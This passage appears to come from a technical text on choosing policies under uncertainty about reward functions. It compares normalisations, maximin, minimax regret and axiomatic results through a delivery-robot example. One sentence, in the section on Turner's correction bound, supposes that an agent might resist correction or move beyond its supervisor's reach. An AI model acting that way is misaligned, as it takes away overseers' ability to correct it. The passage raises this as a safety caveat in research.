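Suppose the designers had written hypothesis i in different units, so that every value J_i(π) became a_i J_i(π) + b_i. The normalised values stay the same if the zero z_i becomes a_i z_i + b_i and the unit u_i becomes a_i u_i. The zero can therefore be the value of a particular policy or the average of several policies' values. The unit can be the difference between two policies' values or the standard deviation of the values on the menu. A normalisation that uses such a zero and unit removes arbitrary offsets and scales.

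Each normalisation treats some quantity as equal under every hypothesis, and the recommendation can depend on which quantity that is, so the result is still not neutral.

| Normalisation | New value of policy π | Removes offset | Removes scale | Treated as equal under every hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | J_i(π) − J_i(π_ref) | Yes | No | Value of the reference policy |
| Weight norm | J_i(π) / size of the weights w_i | No | Yes | Total size of the reward weights |
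| Best value | J_i(π) / J_i* | No | Yes | Best value, measured from zero |
| Range | [J_i(π) − J_i^min] / [J_i* − J_i^min] | Yes | Yes | Values of the worst and best policies |
| Variance | [J_i(π) − M_i] / S_i | Yes | Yes | Mean and spread of values across policies |
| Two fixed outcomes | [J_i(π) − L_i] / [H_i − L_i] | Yes | Yes | Values of two chosen outcomes |

J_i^min is the lowest value of any policy on the menu under hypothesis i, and M_i and S_i are the mean and standard deviation of those policies' values under the same hypothesis. H_i and L_i are the values of a good and a bad outcome that the designers choose in advance.

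### Subtracting a reference policy's value

The simplest normalisation subtracts the value of one fixed policy, such as current practice, under each hypothesis. This removes offsets but not scales. Offsets already have no effect on minimax regret, so the subtraction matters only for maximin.

Suppose the delivery robot replaces a courier whose usual round is worth 5 under Hypothesis 1 and 0 under Hypothesis 2. Relative to the courier, Shortcut is worth 5 under Hypothesis 1 and −6 under Hypothesis 2, Road 2 and 1, and Wait −3 and 2. Maximin picks Road, the only policy that improves on the courier under both hypotheses. Rescaling the rewards under either hypothesis can't turn an improvement into a loss, so maximin picks Road at any scale. If several policies improved on the courier under both hypotheses, maximin's choice among them could still depend on the scales.

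This normalisation assumes that the reference policy is equally good whichever hypothesis is correct. That may be defensible if the reference is a practice everyone already tolerates, but it is harder to defend if the reference is one of the options in dispute. If the reference is a weakly Pareto-optimal policy on the menu, the normalisation makes it a maximin choice, by the earlier proof about offsets.

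### Three reference points in Inverse Reward Design

The two-action example that showed why maximin needs a reference point came from *Inverse Reward Design*, which also compared three ways of choosing one. In its experiments, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer forgets about lava, which is absent from the training map but which the robot encounters later. The designer's reward therefore gives little information about the intended weight on lava, and the robot avoids lava because it plans for the worst of its sampled weights.

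The designer's reward can't determine which value counts as zero. The paper proves that adding a constant to the features on the training map doesn't change the inferred probabilities of the weights, so the researchers had to choose a reference point separately.

One option was the initial state. If its features are zero, staying put has a value of zero under every set of weights, and the robot tries to stay where it is when the sampled rewards disagree strongly. Another was the average feature counts from training, which make the robot fall back on routes that resemble its behaviour on the training map. The third option subtracted, for each set of weights w_i, the constant

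c_i = log of the total, over all trajectories ξ, of exp(reward of ξ under w_i).

In the paper's model of behaviour, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Its reward under the weights w_i, minus c_i, is therefore the logarithm of its probability under those weights, and the planner looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every set of weights.

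For a finite number N of trajectories, the logarithmic constant lies between the best reward and the best reward plus log N, so subtracting it can give results similar to minimax regret. If the garden robot's three policies were the only trajectories, the constants would be 10.05 and 2.31, compared with best rewards of 10 and 2. Subtracting them gives Road a lowest value of −3.05, Wait −8.05 and Shortcut −8.31, so maximin picks Road, as minimax regret does. With many near-best trajectories, the constant can be well above the best reward, and the resemblance to minimax regret is weaker.

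The training feature counts performed best in the paper's initial comparison. The researchers attributed this to the maps being similar: even with lava present, the robot could usually find a route like those available in training. They expected the best reference to depend on the situation. The comparison therefore supports using familiar behaviour as the reference when such behaviour is still possible, but provides little evidence about other cases. The paper also acknowledges that, with any reference, a worst-case planner that avoids unfamiliar terrain would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

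The planner could select one worst set of weights for the whole trajectory or a separate worst set at each step, and the researchers found that this choice had an even larger effect. Selecting separately was substantially more robust, probably because it needs only one sampled set of weights that makes lava bad, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single sampled set that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

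A reference point can also limit what an agent gets credit for. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding an agent partly for the prospects it leaves to others who act after it. One version compares those prospects with the initial state and penalises the agent for making them worse, but gives no credit for making them better. Another version multiplies each of the others' expected values by a hand-set "caring coefficient" and uses the lowest result. Because this version has no reference point, raising a person's coefficient can make the agent pay them less attention. This can happen when all the values are positive, since a higher coefficient then makes that person's weighted value less likely to be the lowest.

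### Improvement over an expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use an expert's behaviour as the reference. An apprentice observes the expert and knows which features matter, but not how much each one matters. Let μ(π) be the list of expected discounted feature totals under policy π, and μ_E the expert's totals. The apprentice seeks a policy, or a mixture of policies, that attains

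max over π of min over w of w · [μ(π) − μ_E],

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. This is maximin applied to the improvement over the expert.

The best guaranteed improvement is never negative. For any fixed weights, some available policy is optimal and so does at least as well as the expert. The minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games lets us swap the maximum and the minimum, so a single mixture of policies does at least as well as the expert under all the weights. If some mixture exceeds the expert's total on every feature, the guaranteed improvement is positive.

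Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds such a mixture by keeping a weight for each feature. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The final mixture gives each round's policy equal probability. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

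The apprentice can surpass the expert only because the weights are non-negative, which means that the designers know whether more of each feature is good or bad. When they don't know, they can add a copy of each feature with the opposite sign. The opponent can then count any departure from the expert's totals as a loss, so the best guaranteed improvement is zero, and the apprentice attains it by matching those totals. An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng aimed at such a match. Syed and Schapire point out that it keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's, even when the expert performs badly.

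When there is no expert to observe, Syed and Schapire set the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, to zero, which turns the game into ordinary maximin. Policies are then compared with a reference point where every feature is zero.

### Bounding the size of the reward weights

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 also limits the scale of each hypothesis. Multiplying the reward by 10 multiplies every weight by 10, and dividing the weights by the sum of their absolute values undoes this. Abbeel and Ng used a similar bound, requiring that sum to be at most 1.

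This method removes the reward's unit but leaves the units of the features. Suppose the speed hypothesis puts all its weight on minutes saved and the garden hypothesis puts all its weight on plants left standing. After normalisation, both weights are 1, and a route that saves ten minutes scores 10 under the speed hypothesis. If an engineer records time in seconds instead, the normalised weight is still 1, but the same route scores 600, which scales up the speed hypothesis by a factor of 60 relative to the garden hypothesis. Syed and Schapire limit this problem by requiring every feature to lie between −1 and 1, but someone still has to decide how much time saved counts as 1.

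The choice of norm, meaning the measure of total size, also affects how hypotheses compare. One hypothesis might spread its weight equally over 100 features while another puts all its weight on a single feature. If the absolute weights must add up to 1, each of the 100 weights is 0.01. If the squared weights must add up to 1, each is 0.1. The single weight is 1 in both cases, so switching from the first norm to the second makes the spread-out hypothesis ten times larger relative to the other. Neither norm removes offsets from the reward.

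### Dividing by the best value

The ratio J_i(π) / J_i* expresses a policy's value as a share of the best achievable value. It removes the scale, but it makes sense only if the best value is positive and the zero point isn't set by convention. Rewards that count money earned or parcels delivered might qualify.

In the robot's original units, the ratios under the two hypotheses are 1 and −3 for Shortcut, 0.7 and 0.5 for Road, and 0.2 and 1 for Wait. Applying maximin to these ratios selects Road, as does minimising the largest relative regret, [J_i* − J_i(π)] / J_i*. The two rules always agree because relative regret is 1 minus the ratio.

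*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains that absolute regret changes when the reward is rescaled, while relative regret changes when the reward is shifted. For example, adding 100 to every value under Hypothesis 1 brings all three ratios there close to 1, and both rules switch to Wait. Adding 100 under Hypothesis 2 instead switches both to Shortcut.

A negative best value reverses the ranking. If the designers subtract 20 from Hypothesis 1, the values become −10, −13 and −18, and the ratios become 1, 1.3 and 1.8. The slowest policy, Wait, now has the highest ratio. Dividing by the absolute value of J_i* restores the order, but the best policy under Hypothesis 1 then scores −1, while the best policy under the other hypothesis scores 1. A best value near zero makes the ratios extremely large.

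*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of this normalisation to rewards learned from several experts' demonstrations. It divides each learned reward by the absolute value of the return of a policy trained to imitate that expert. The agent then learns how to weight the rewards by asking a person to compare pairs of trajectories. Without the division, a single answer could rule out a large part of the possible weights if one reward had very large values. The normalisation only has to keep this learning stable, because the person's answers set the trade-off between rewards, whereas a worst-case rule has no later step to correct the scaling.

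### Mapping the worst value to 0 and the best to 1

Range normalisation gives the worst policy on the menu a value of 0 and the best a value of 1 under every hypothesis. Economists who compare different people's utilities call this the zero–one rule. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the same convention for weighing moral theories, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

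After range normalisation, maximin and minimax regret always select the same policies. The best policy under each hypothesis has a value of 1, so a policy's regret is 1 minus its normalised value. Its largest regret is therefore 1 minus its lowest value, and minimising the largest regret maximises the lowest value. The same argument works for any normalisation that gives every hypothesis's best policy the same value.

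The robot's range is 8 under both hypotheses, from 2 to 10 under Hypothesis 1 and from −6 to 2 under Hypothesis 2. The normalised values are 1 and 0 for Shortcut, 0.625 and 0.875 for Road, and 0 and 1 for Wait. The robot takes Road under both rules, whatever the original units, because shifting or rescaling either hypothesis doesn't change the normalised values.

The convention assumes that the stakes are equal under every hypothesis. If only Road and Wait were available, Road would score 1 under Hypothesis 1 and 0 under Hypothesis 2, and Wait would score 0 and 1. Road and Wait would tie under both rules, and a robot that could randomise would toss a fair coin. The same tie occurs between any two policies if each is better under a different hypothesis, even if one hypothesis concerns a scratched parcel and the other an injured child. If all policies have the same value under a hypothesis,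 there is no range to divide by, but the designers can leave that hypothesis out because it gives no reason to choose between the policies.

Other economists and philosophers have questioned why the worst and best values deserve special treatment. Amartya Sen suggested setting the worst option's utility to 0 and making the utilities add up to 1. For a fixed number of options, this equalises the gap between the mean and the worst value. Andrew Sepielli asked why we shouldn't equalise the gap between the mean and the best value instead.

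### A policy nobody would choose

Suppose the robot could also drive back and forth over the flower beds until its battery died. This policy, Vandalise, is worth −90 under Hypothesis 1 and −7 under Hypothesis 2. The other three policies are worth more under both hypotheses.

| Policy | Range value, Hyp. 1 | Range value, Hyp. 2 | Lowest range value | Largest raw regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 8 |
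| Road | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.89 | **3** |
| Wait | 0.92 | 1.00 | **0.92** | 8 |
| Vandalise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100 |

Adding Vandalise increases the range of Hypothesis 1 from 8 to 100, but that of Hypothesis 2 only from 8 to 9. On the normalised scale, differences in speed are now small, while differences in damage to the garden are almost as large as before. Wait's largest normalised regret falls from 1 to 0.08, below Road's 0.11, so the robot switches from Road to Wait. A robot that could randomise would mix Road and Wait in almost equal proportions, whereas before it would have mixed Shortcut and Road.

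Raw minimax regret still picks Road, because Vandalise isn't the best policy under either hypothesis and so doesn't change the regret of the other policies. Raw regret avoids this problem only by keeping the original units, and its pick can still change when someone adds a policy that is best under some hypothesis.

In a sequential problem, the worst policy often depends on arbitrary modelling choices. If a simulator allows the robot to fall into a pond, this may lower the minimum value far more under one reward hypothesis than under another. Adding this possibility to the simulator could then change the robot's route, even though the robot would never go near the pond.

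### How little proportional regret can guarantee

Turner defines proportional regret as

[J_i* − J_i(π)] / [J_i* − J_i^min],

where the minimum covers all policies. This is 1 minus the range-normalised value, so it lies between 0 and 1. Turner sets it to zero when every policy has the same value. He proves that it doesn't change when someone multiplies the reward by a positive number and adds a constant at every step of an endless process.

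Turner also proves that it can be impossible to keep proportional regret low. Suppose the reward set contains a reward function R and its reverse, −mR + b, with m positive. A policy with proportional regret x under R has proportional regret 1 − x under the reverse. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so no policy can guarantee losing less than half of the attainable range. The set contains many such pairs if its only restriction is that every state's reward lies between the same two numbers. In his example, an agent moves between two states, and each of two possible reward functions rewards a different state. Alternating between the states loses half of the attainable range under both functions, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

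The garden robot's two hypotheses rank the policies in opposite orders, yet Road's largest proportional regret is only 0.375, because its value is most of the way from the worst to the best under both. If the values under Hypothesis 2 were instead −10, −7 and −2, the exact reverse of Hypothesis 1, Road's largest proportional regret would be 0.625. Choosing Shortcut or Wait with equal probability would reduce the largest proportional regret to 0.5, the lowest possible. Low worst-case regret therefore requires information about the reward that rules out such reversals, and no choice of units can replace that information.

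Later correction can also help. Turner supposes that a supervisor learns the correct reward after t steps and can then give the agent the best policy for it. If the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps, its proportional regret under any reward function is at most

1 − γ^(t+k).

With γ = 0.99, correction after 10 steps and a return within 5, the bound is about 0.14. Turner calls assuming perfect correction optimistic, since an agent might resist correction or move out of the supervisor's reach. He also describes an environment with an irreversible early choice, where later correction gives no useful protection against the worst case.

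### Equalising the variance

Variance normalisation subtracts the mean of the values on the menu and divides by their standard deviation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour it for moral uncertainty, where someone doesn't know which moral theory is correct. They look for a scale that gives every theory "equal say" and formalise this in two ways. Variance normalisation is the only method they can derive under both. The first can also lead to range normalisation or a method based on distance from the median, depending on the further axioms. The second can also lead to a method based on the average difference between pairs of options.

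One collaborator of the three philosophers did not find the case decisive, and writes in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that their search for a principled normalisation had, "in a certain sense", failed.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue for variance normalisation with a different decision rule in mind, maximising expected choice-worthiness. This rule averages the strength of the reasons for an option across theories, weighted by each theory's probability. Equalising variance limits how far one theory can dominate that average. Under a worst-case rule, which takes no average, a hypothesis with ordinary variance can still determine the choice by assigning one policy an unusually low value.

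Without Vandalise, both rules pick Road under variance normalisation. With Vandalise, the standard deviations are 41.8 and 4.0. Minimax regret now picks Wait, whose largest normalised regret is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for Road. Maximin still picks Road, whose lowest normalised value is 0.59, compared with 0.47 for Wait. The rules can disagree because the best policy's normalised value differs between the hypotheses, at 0.66 under Hypothesis 1 and 1.12 under Hypothesis 2. Removing both offsets and scales is therefore not enough to make the rules agree.

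The variance also depends on how the designers count policies. If they list waiting on the left side of the gate and waiting on the right as separate policies with identical values, both variances change, but the range does not. A sequential problem with randomised policies has infinitely many policies, so the designers must choose how to weight them before computing a variance.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, avoid this by working with actions. For each moral theory, they compute the variance of the long-run values of the available actions in a state, then average it over the states the agent visits. They use the result to scale each theory's vote on the next action. The states visited depend on the agent's policy, which depends on the votes, and Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which the procedure can't converge.

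Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments use grid-world versions of the trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one bystander. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. When they multiplied the deontological penalty by 10, an agent that averaged the raw values behaved very differently, but one that used variance normalisation did not.

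Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Both theories rank this action last, yet adding it made the variance-normalised agent stop diverting the trolley in many cases. Doomsday increased the utilitarian variance more, which weakened the utilitarian vote for diverting the trolley, just as Vandalise weakened the speed hypothesis. They note that a program could detect and delete an action this bad, but see no obvious way to extend this remedy to more complicated cases.

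Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose setting the scale using more than the current menu of options. They call a normalisation narrow if it uses only the options now available, and broad if it uses the expected variance or range over all the menus the decision-maker might face. They prove that every narrow statistical method can lead to cycles when someone maximises expected choice-worthiness. For example, when range normalisation is applied to two options, each theory gives one option 1 and the other 0, so the option favoured by theories with more total probability wins. If three equally likely theories rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A broad normalisation avoids this cycle by fixing the scale before the current menu is known, but it needs a probability for every menu that might arise.

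### Fixing two outcomes

The designers can instead choose two outcomes, one good and one bad, and assign them values of 1 and 0 under every hypothesis. If these outcomes don't depend on the menu, adding Vandalise to it doesn't change the other policies' normalised values.

A standard gamble can obtain such values from a user. The designers ask what probability of the good outcome, with the bad outcome otherwise, would be exactly as desirable as Road for certain. If the user answers 0.7, Road's normalised value is 0.7. If the user can say only that the probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the designers can keep every reward hypothesis that puts Road's value in that interval, and all of them share the same two fixed points. Under each hypothesis, a regret of 0.15 is then as bad as a 15-percentage-point fall in the chance of getting the good outcome rather than the bad one.

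For the robot, let the good outcome be immediate delivery with the garden untouched, worth 12 under Hypothesis 1 and 4 under Hypothesis 2. Let the bad outcome be a very late delivery across a damaged garden, worth −8 and −6 respectively. The normalised values under the two hypotheses are then 0.9 and 0 for Shortcut, 0.75 and 0.7 for Road, and 0.5 and 0.8 for Wait. Maximin value and minimax regret both pick Road. The two rules need not agree, because the best available policy's normalised value can differ between hypotheses.

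The result still depends on which outcomes the designers choose. Suppose they replace the bad outcome with one in which the parcel is also destroyed, worth −188 under Hypothesis 1 and still −6 under Hypothesis 2. The values under Hypothesis 1 become 0.99, 0.975 and 0.95, while those under Hypothesis 2 stay the same. Both rules now pick Wait. The new bad outcome has much the same effect as Vandalise, except that the designers chose it deliberately and can explain why.

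Every hypothesis must also rank the good outcome above the bad one. If a hypothesis ranks them equally, its unit is zero. If it ranks them the other way round, normalisation reverses its ranking of all the policies. For example, two outcomes that differ only in damage to the garden would be a poor choice if one hypothesis is indifferent to the garden.

Standard gambles can't be used to tell whether the difference between the bad outcome and the good one matters equally under every hypothesis. Skalse and colleagues showed that even a complete set of preferences between gambles doesn't determine the scale of the reward. The designers have to justify assuming equal importance in another way, for example by choosing two outcomes whose difference matters for a reason that all the hypotheses share.

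## Can any rule avoid both arbitrary units and dependence on the menu?

Range and variance normalisation remove arbitrary units but make the decision depend on the menu. Using two fixed outcomes to set the scale requires someone to choose them. In the early 1950s, mathematicians and economists began to study such trade-offs by listing the properties a good decision rule should have and proving which rules have them.

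### Milnor's axioms

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951; published as a book chapter in 1954) studies tables in which each row is an act and each column is a possible state of the world. It lists ten axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule might have, and compares several rules against them. If the rows are policies and the columns are reward hypotheses, four of the axioms concern units and menus.

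| Axiom | Change that should not affect the ranking of the existing policies | Maximin value | Minimax regret | Equal-weight average | Range-normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every value under one hypothesis | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Row adjunction | Adding a policy | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Special row adjunction | Adding a policy that some existing policy matches or beats under every hypothesis | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
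| Column duplication | Listing a hypothesis twice | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

A policy's lowest value depends only on its own row, so adding another policy can't change it. Its regret also depends on the best value in each column, which a new policy can raise. Listing a hypothesis twice affects neither rule, because the copy has the same values and regrets as the original.

The equal-weight average satisfies both row adjunction and column linearity. Milnor proved that it is the only rule that does so while also ranking all the acts consistently, preferring an act that is better in every column, and treating the columns alike. But the average depends on how finely the designers divide the possibilities. If they list each hypothesis once, the robot takes Road. If they list the garden hypothesis six times, the speed hypothesis gets a weight of 1/7, and the robot waits. An agent with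 a prior would split the garden hypothesis's probability among the copies, but these rules are meant for agents without a prior.

Column linearity is easiest to defend when chance settles part of the outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot or a gardener delivers the parcel. The gardener is slow but tidies the flower beds on the way, so delivery by the gardener is worth 0 under Hypothesis 1 and 20 under Hypothesis 2. The robot's choice matters only if the toss selects the robot, so the gardener's values seem irrelevant to that choice. But maximin switches from Wait to Shortcut, because the expected values under Hypotheses 1 and 2 become 5 and 7 for Shortcut, 3.5 and 10.5 for Road, and 1 and 11 for Wait. Minimax regret still picks Road, because the toss halves every regret.

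Treating the columns alike is harder to defend when they are reward hypotheses. Under Milnor's symmetry axiom, swapping the labels of two columns can't change how the options are ranked, so a 7 in one column must count the same as a 7 in the other. That is reasonable if a single utility function evaluates the outcomes in every state, but each reward hypothesis has its own utility function.

Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that the axiomatic case for both maximin and minimax regret depends on symmetry between states. They give each state its own set of possible payoffs and allow payoffs to be swapped between two states only when those payoffs can occur in both. If the payoff ranges overlap, slightly modified versions of Milnor's axioms still single out maximin and minimax regret. But if every payoff in the good states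 exceeds every payoff in the bad ones, the axioms for maximin also permit a rule that ignores the bad states and applies maximin to the good ones. Minimax regret is likewise no longer the only rule its axioms permit, even though it uses only payoff differences within each state.

Adding a constant to the values under one reward hypothesis can change whether their range overlaps with the range under another. The robot's values run from 2 to 10 under Hypothesis 1 and from −6 to 2 under Hypothesis 2, so the ranges meet only at 2. If no other values were possible, Puppe and Schlag's condition would fail, but adding 4 to every value under Hypothesis 2 would satisfy it.

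### A fourth policy that the robot doesn't choose

Suppose a builder leaves a plank across the garden pond. The policy of crossing it, called Gamble, is worth 18 if speed matters most and −20 if the garden matters most. The robot can't randomise.

| Policy | Value, Hyp. 1 | Value, Hyp. 2 | Lowest value | Largest regret without Gamble | Largest regret with Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −6 | −6 | 8 | **8** |
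| Road | 7 | 1 | 1 | **3** | 11 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | **2** | 8 | 16 |
| Gamble | 18 | −20 | −20 | – | 22 |

Adding Gamble raises the best value under Hypothesis 1 from 10 to 18, which adds 8 to the regret of every other policy under that hypothesis. Road's largest regret rises to 11. Shortcut's largest regret remains 8, because its regret under Hypothesis 1 rises from 0 to 8, which only equals its regret under Hypothesis 2. Minimax regret therefore selects Shortcut instead of Road, even though it ranks Gamble last. Maximin still selects Wait.

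Randomising doesn't remove the dependence on the menu. With Gamble available, a robot that can randomise takes Gamble with probability 0.31 and Road otherwise, and its largest regret is 7.56. If Gamble were worth −40 under Hypothesis 2, the robot would never take it, but adding it to the menu would still change the recommendation from a mixture with a 20 per cent chance of Shortcut to Shortcut for certain.

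Adding policies can change what minimax regret selects as freely as adding offsets changes what maximin selects. Take any weakly Pareto-optimal policy π† and a number K at least as large as its largest regret. For each hypothesis under which the regret of π† is below K, add a policy worth J_i(π†) + K under that hypothesis and very little under the others. The regret of π† is now K under every hypothesis. No old policy beats π† under every hypothesis, so each has a regret of at least K under at least one, and the new policies have very large regrets. Minimax regret can therefore select π†. To make the robot wait, for example, the designers could add a policy of tending the flower beds all day, worth −30 under Hypothesis 1 and 10 under Hypothesis 2. The largest regrets would then be 16 for Shortcut, 9 for Road and 8 for Wait.

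### Chernoff's objection and the replies

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised three objections to minimax regret in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954). First, nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret, which would make a fall from 5 to 3 as bad as a fall from 11 to 9. Second, a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large one in another. For example, the rule ranks an option with regrets of 9.9 and 9.99 in two states above an option with regrets of 0 and 10. The third objection, which he considered very serious, was that removing an option that would not be chosen anyway can change the choice among the rest. This is like a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis when the only answers are yes and no, then switches to no on learning that "undecided" is also allowed.

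Some menu effects are sensible because the new option is evidence about the state of the world. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant might order the salmon, then switch to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails, because snails suggest a good cook. This reasoning doesn't justify minimax regret, because an agent using that rule would switch to Shortcut even if the plank were no evidence of what the designers want.

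Another reply is to compare policies two at a time, computing regret only within each pair. With two hypotheses, this method ranks policies by the sum of their values, so Road wins with or without Gamble. With three hypotheses, it can produce cycles. Suppose policies A, B and C have values (3, 2, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (2, 0, 3) under the three hypotheses. A's largest regret against B is 2 and B's largest regret against A is 3, so A beats B. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A.

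Later theorists accepted menu dependence and asked which other conditions a rule could then satisfy. In Puppe and Schlag's version, maximin is the only rule that satisfies the axioms the two rules share, full independence from added options, and a weak condition about unavoidable risk. This weak condition covers only risks with the same payoffs in every state. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the shared axioms, the full risk condition, and a weak menu condition. The full risk condition also covers cases like the gardener's. The weak menu condition requires the ranking to stay the same when someone adds an option that is not the sole best in any state, so it applies to adding Vandalise but not to adding Gamble.

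*Statistical decisions under ambiguity* (Stoye, 2011) likewise identifies the full risk condition as the axiom that favours minimax regret over maximin. A companion paper, *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011), proposes using failures of menu independence to detect ambiguity, where a person's beliefs don't amount to a single probability distribution. On this account, the robot's reversal reflects its lack of a prior.

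Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, allows for partial beliefs. One special case of his model minimises the largest expected regret over a set of priors. As Puppe and Schlag explain, this is Savage's rule if the set contains every prior, and expected utility if it contains only one. Even rough probabilities can prevent a reversal. Suppose the robot's designers can say only that Hypothesis 1 has a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. With Gamble on the menu, the largest expected regret is 7 for Road, 8 for Shortcut, 9.6 for Wait and 11 for Gamble, so the robot stays with Road. If the upper limit is above 0.7, it switches to Shortcut.

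### Reward hypotheses as voters

Ranking options by their average reward across hypotheses doesn't depend on offsets or the menu, but it does depend on the scales. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, bears on whether a rule can avoid that dependence too. Ecoffet and Lehman apply the theorem to moral theories with incomparable rewards, treating each theory as a voter. Arrow's voters submit only rankings, whereas reward hypotheses also contain numbers. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even with numbers if each voter's scale and zero are arbitrary.

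Suppose there are at least three policies and finitely many hypotheses, and a rule must produce a complete, consistent ranking for every possible table of values. It must also meet three conditions:

- Unanimity: if A has a higher value than B under every hypothesis, the rule ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of A and B depends only on their own values under each hypothesis.
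- Invariance: giving each hypothesis its own offset and positive scale doesn't change the ranking.

Then there is one hypothesis such that the rule ranks A above B whenever A has a higher value than B under that hypothesis, whatever the other hypotheses imply.

The proof first shows that the sizes of the differences can't matter. By independence, the rule must compare Road and Wait using only their values, which are 7 and 2 under Hypothesis 1 and 1 and 2 under Hypothesis 2. A change of units turns these into 1 and 0 under Hypothesis 1 and 0 and 1 under Hypothesis 2. By invariance, the ranking must stay the same, so the rule can't take into account that Road gains 5 under one hypothesis and loses only 1 under the other. It can use only the order of the two policies under each hypothesis.

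The rest is Arrow's argument, which is short for two hypotheses. Suppose A is better than B under Hypothesis 1, B is better than A under Hypothesis 2, and the rule ranks A at least as high as B. (If it ranks B higher, the same argument works with the roles of the two hypotheses swapped.) Now add a policy C so that the order is A, B, C under Hypothesis 1 and B, C, A under Hypothesis 2. The rule must rank B above C by unanimity, so it must also rank A above C, although C is better than A under Hypothesis 2. By independence, the rule ranks A above C in every table where the two hypotheses disagree about them in this way.

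Hypothesis 1 also determines the ranking of other pairs. Suppose the order is B, A, C under Hypothesis 1 and C, B, A under Hypothesis 2. The combined ranking puts B above A by unanimity and A above C by the previous step, so it puts B above C, as Hypothesis 1 does. Similar steps cover every pair, including those where Hypothesis 2 is indifferent. With more than two hypotheses, the argument starts from the full set, which determines the combined ranking by unanimity, and shows that any set that determines the ranking can be narrowed to a single hypothesis that also does.

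In the garden example, such a rule either always picks the best policy for speed or always picks the best policy for the flower beds. It can never pick Road, even though Road is a close second under both hypotheses.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two policies, or when the rule has to handle only certain tables. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) similarly addresses a related difficulty by restricting the decision problem. It lists eight desirable properties, which none of the common criteria satisfies in full, and identifies conditions under which an iterated form of minimax regret does.

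The robot could also toss a coin to pick a hypothesis and then follow the best policy for that hypothesis. This doesn't depend on reward units, but it gives an even mixture of Shortcut and Wait, worth 6 under one hypothesis and −2 under the other, and Road is better under both. Ecoffet and Lehman also try giving each theory an equal budget of votes to spend over time. They suspect, but don't prove, that this method satisfies independence but not unanimity. Voters have an incentive to spend all their votes on their favourite action, so an action that is nobody's favourite, such as Road, can't win, however good a compromise it is.

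### What each rule assumes instead

Maximin satisfies unanimity and independence but not invariance. It requires levels to be comparable, so that a value of 1 under the garden hypothesis is worse than a value of 7 under the speed hypothesis. It doesn't require differences to be comparable. If we cube every value in the original table, the lowest values become −216 for Shortcut, 1 for Road and 8 for Wait, so a robot that can't randomise still waits.

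Minimax regret, by contrast, needs no common zero, but it treats a loss of 3 under one hypothesis as equal to a loss of 3 under another. Cubing the values changes the relative sizes of the losses and moves its choice from Road to Shortcut. It also fails independence, because it measures each loss against the best option on the menu. A rule can compare differences across hypotheses without depending on the menu, as an average with fixed weights does, but the average requires those weights, and minimax regret uses the menu instead.

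Range-normalised regret satisfies unanimity and invariance, so neither levels nor differences have to be comparable beforehand, but like raw regret it fails independence.

### A bargaining solution with the same formula

Bargaining theorists also wanted a rule that doesn't compare the units of different people's utilities. In a two-person bargaining problem, the parties can agree on any utility pair in a given set, and if they fail to agree, they receive a fixed pair called the disagreement point. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). It uses the largest gain over the disagreement point that each party could get without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. The solution is the best agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their respective largest gains.

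If the two hypotheses are the parties, mixtures of policies are allowed, and the disagreement point is the lowest value under each hypothesis (2 and −6), the solution is the same as maximin on range-normalised values. The robot takes Shortcut with probability 0.2 and Road otherwise, and the expected value under each hypothesis is 70 per cent of the way from its lowest value to its highest.

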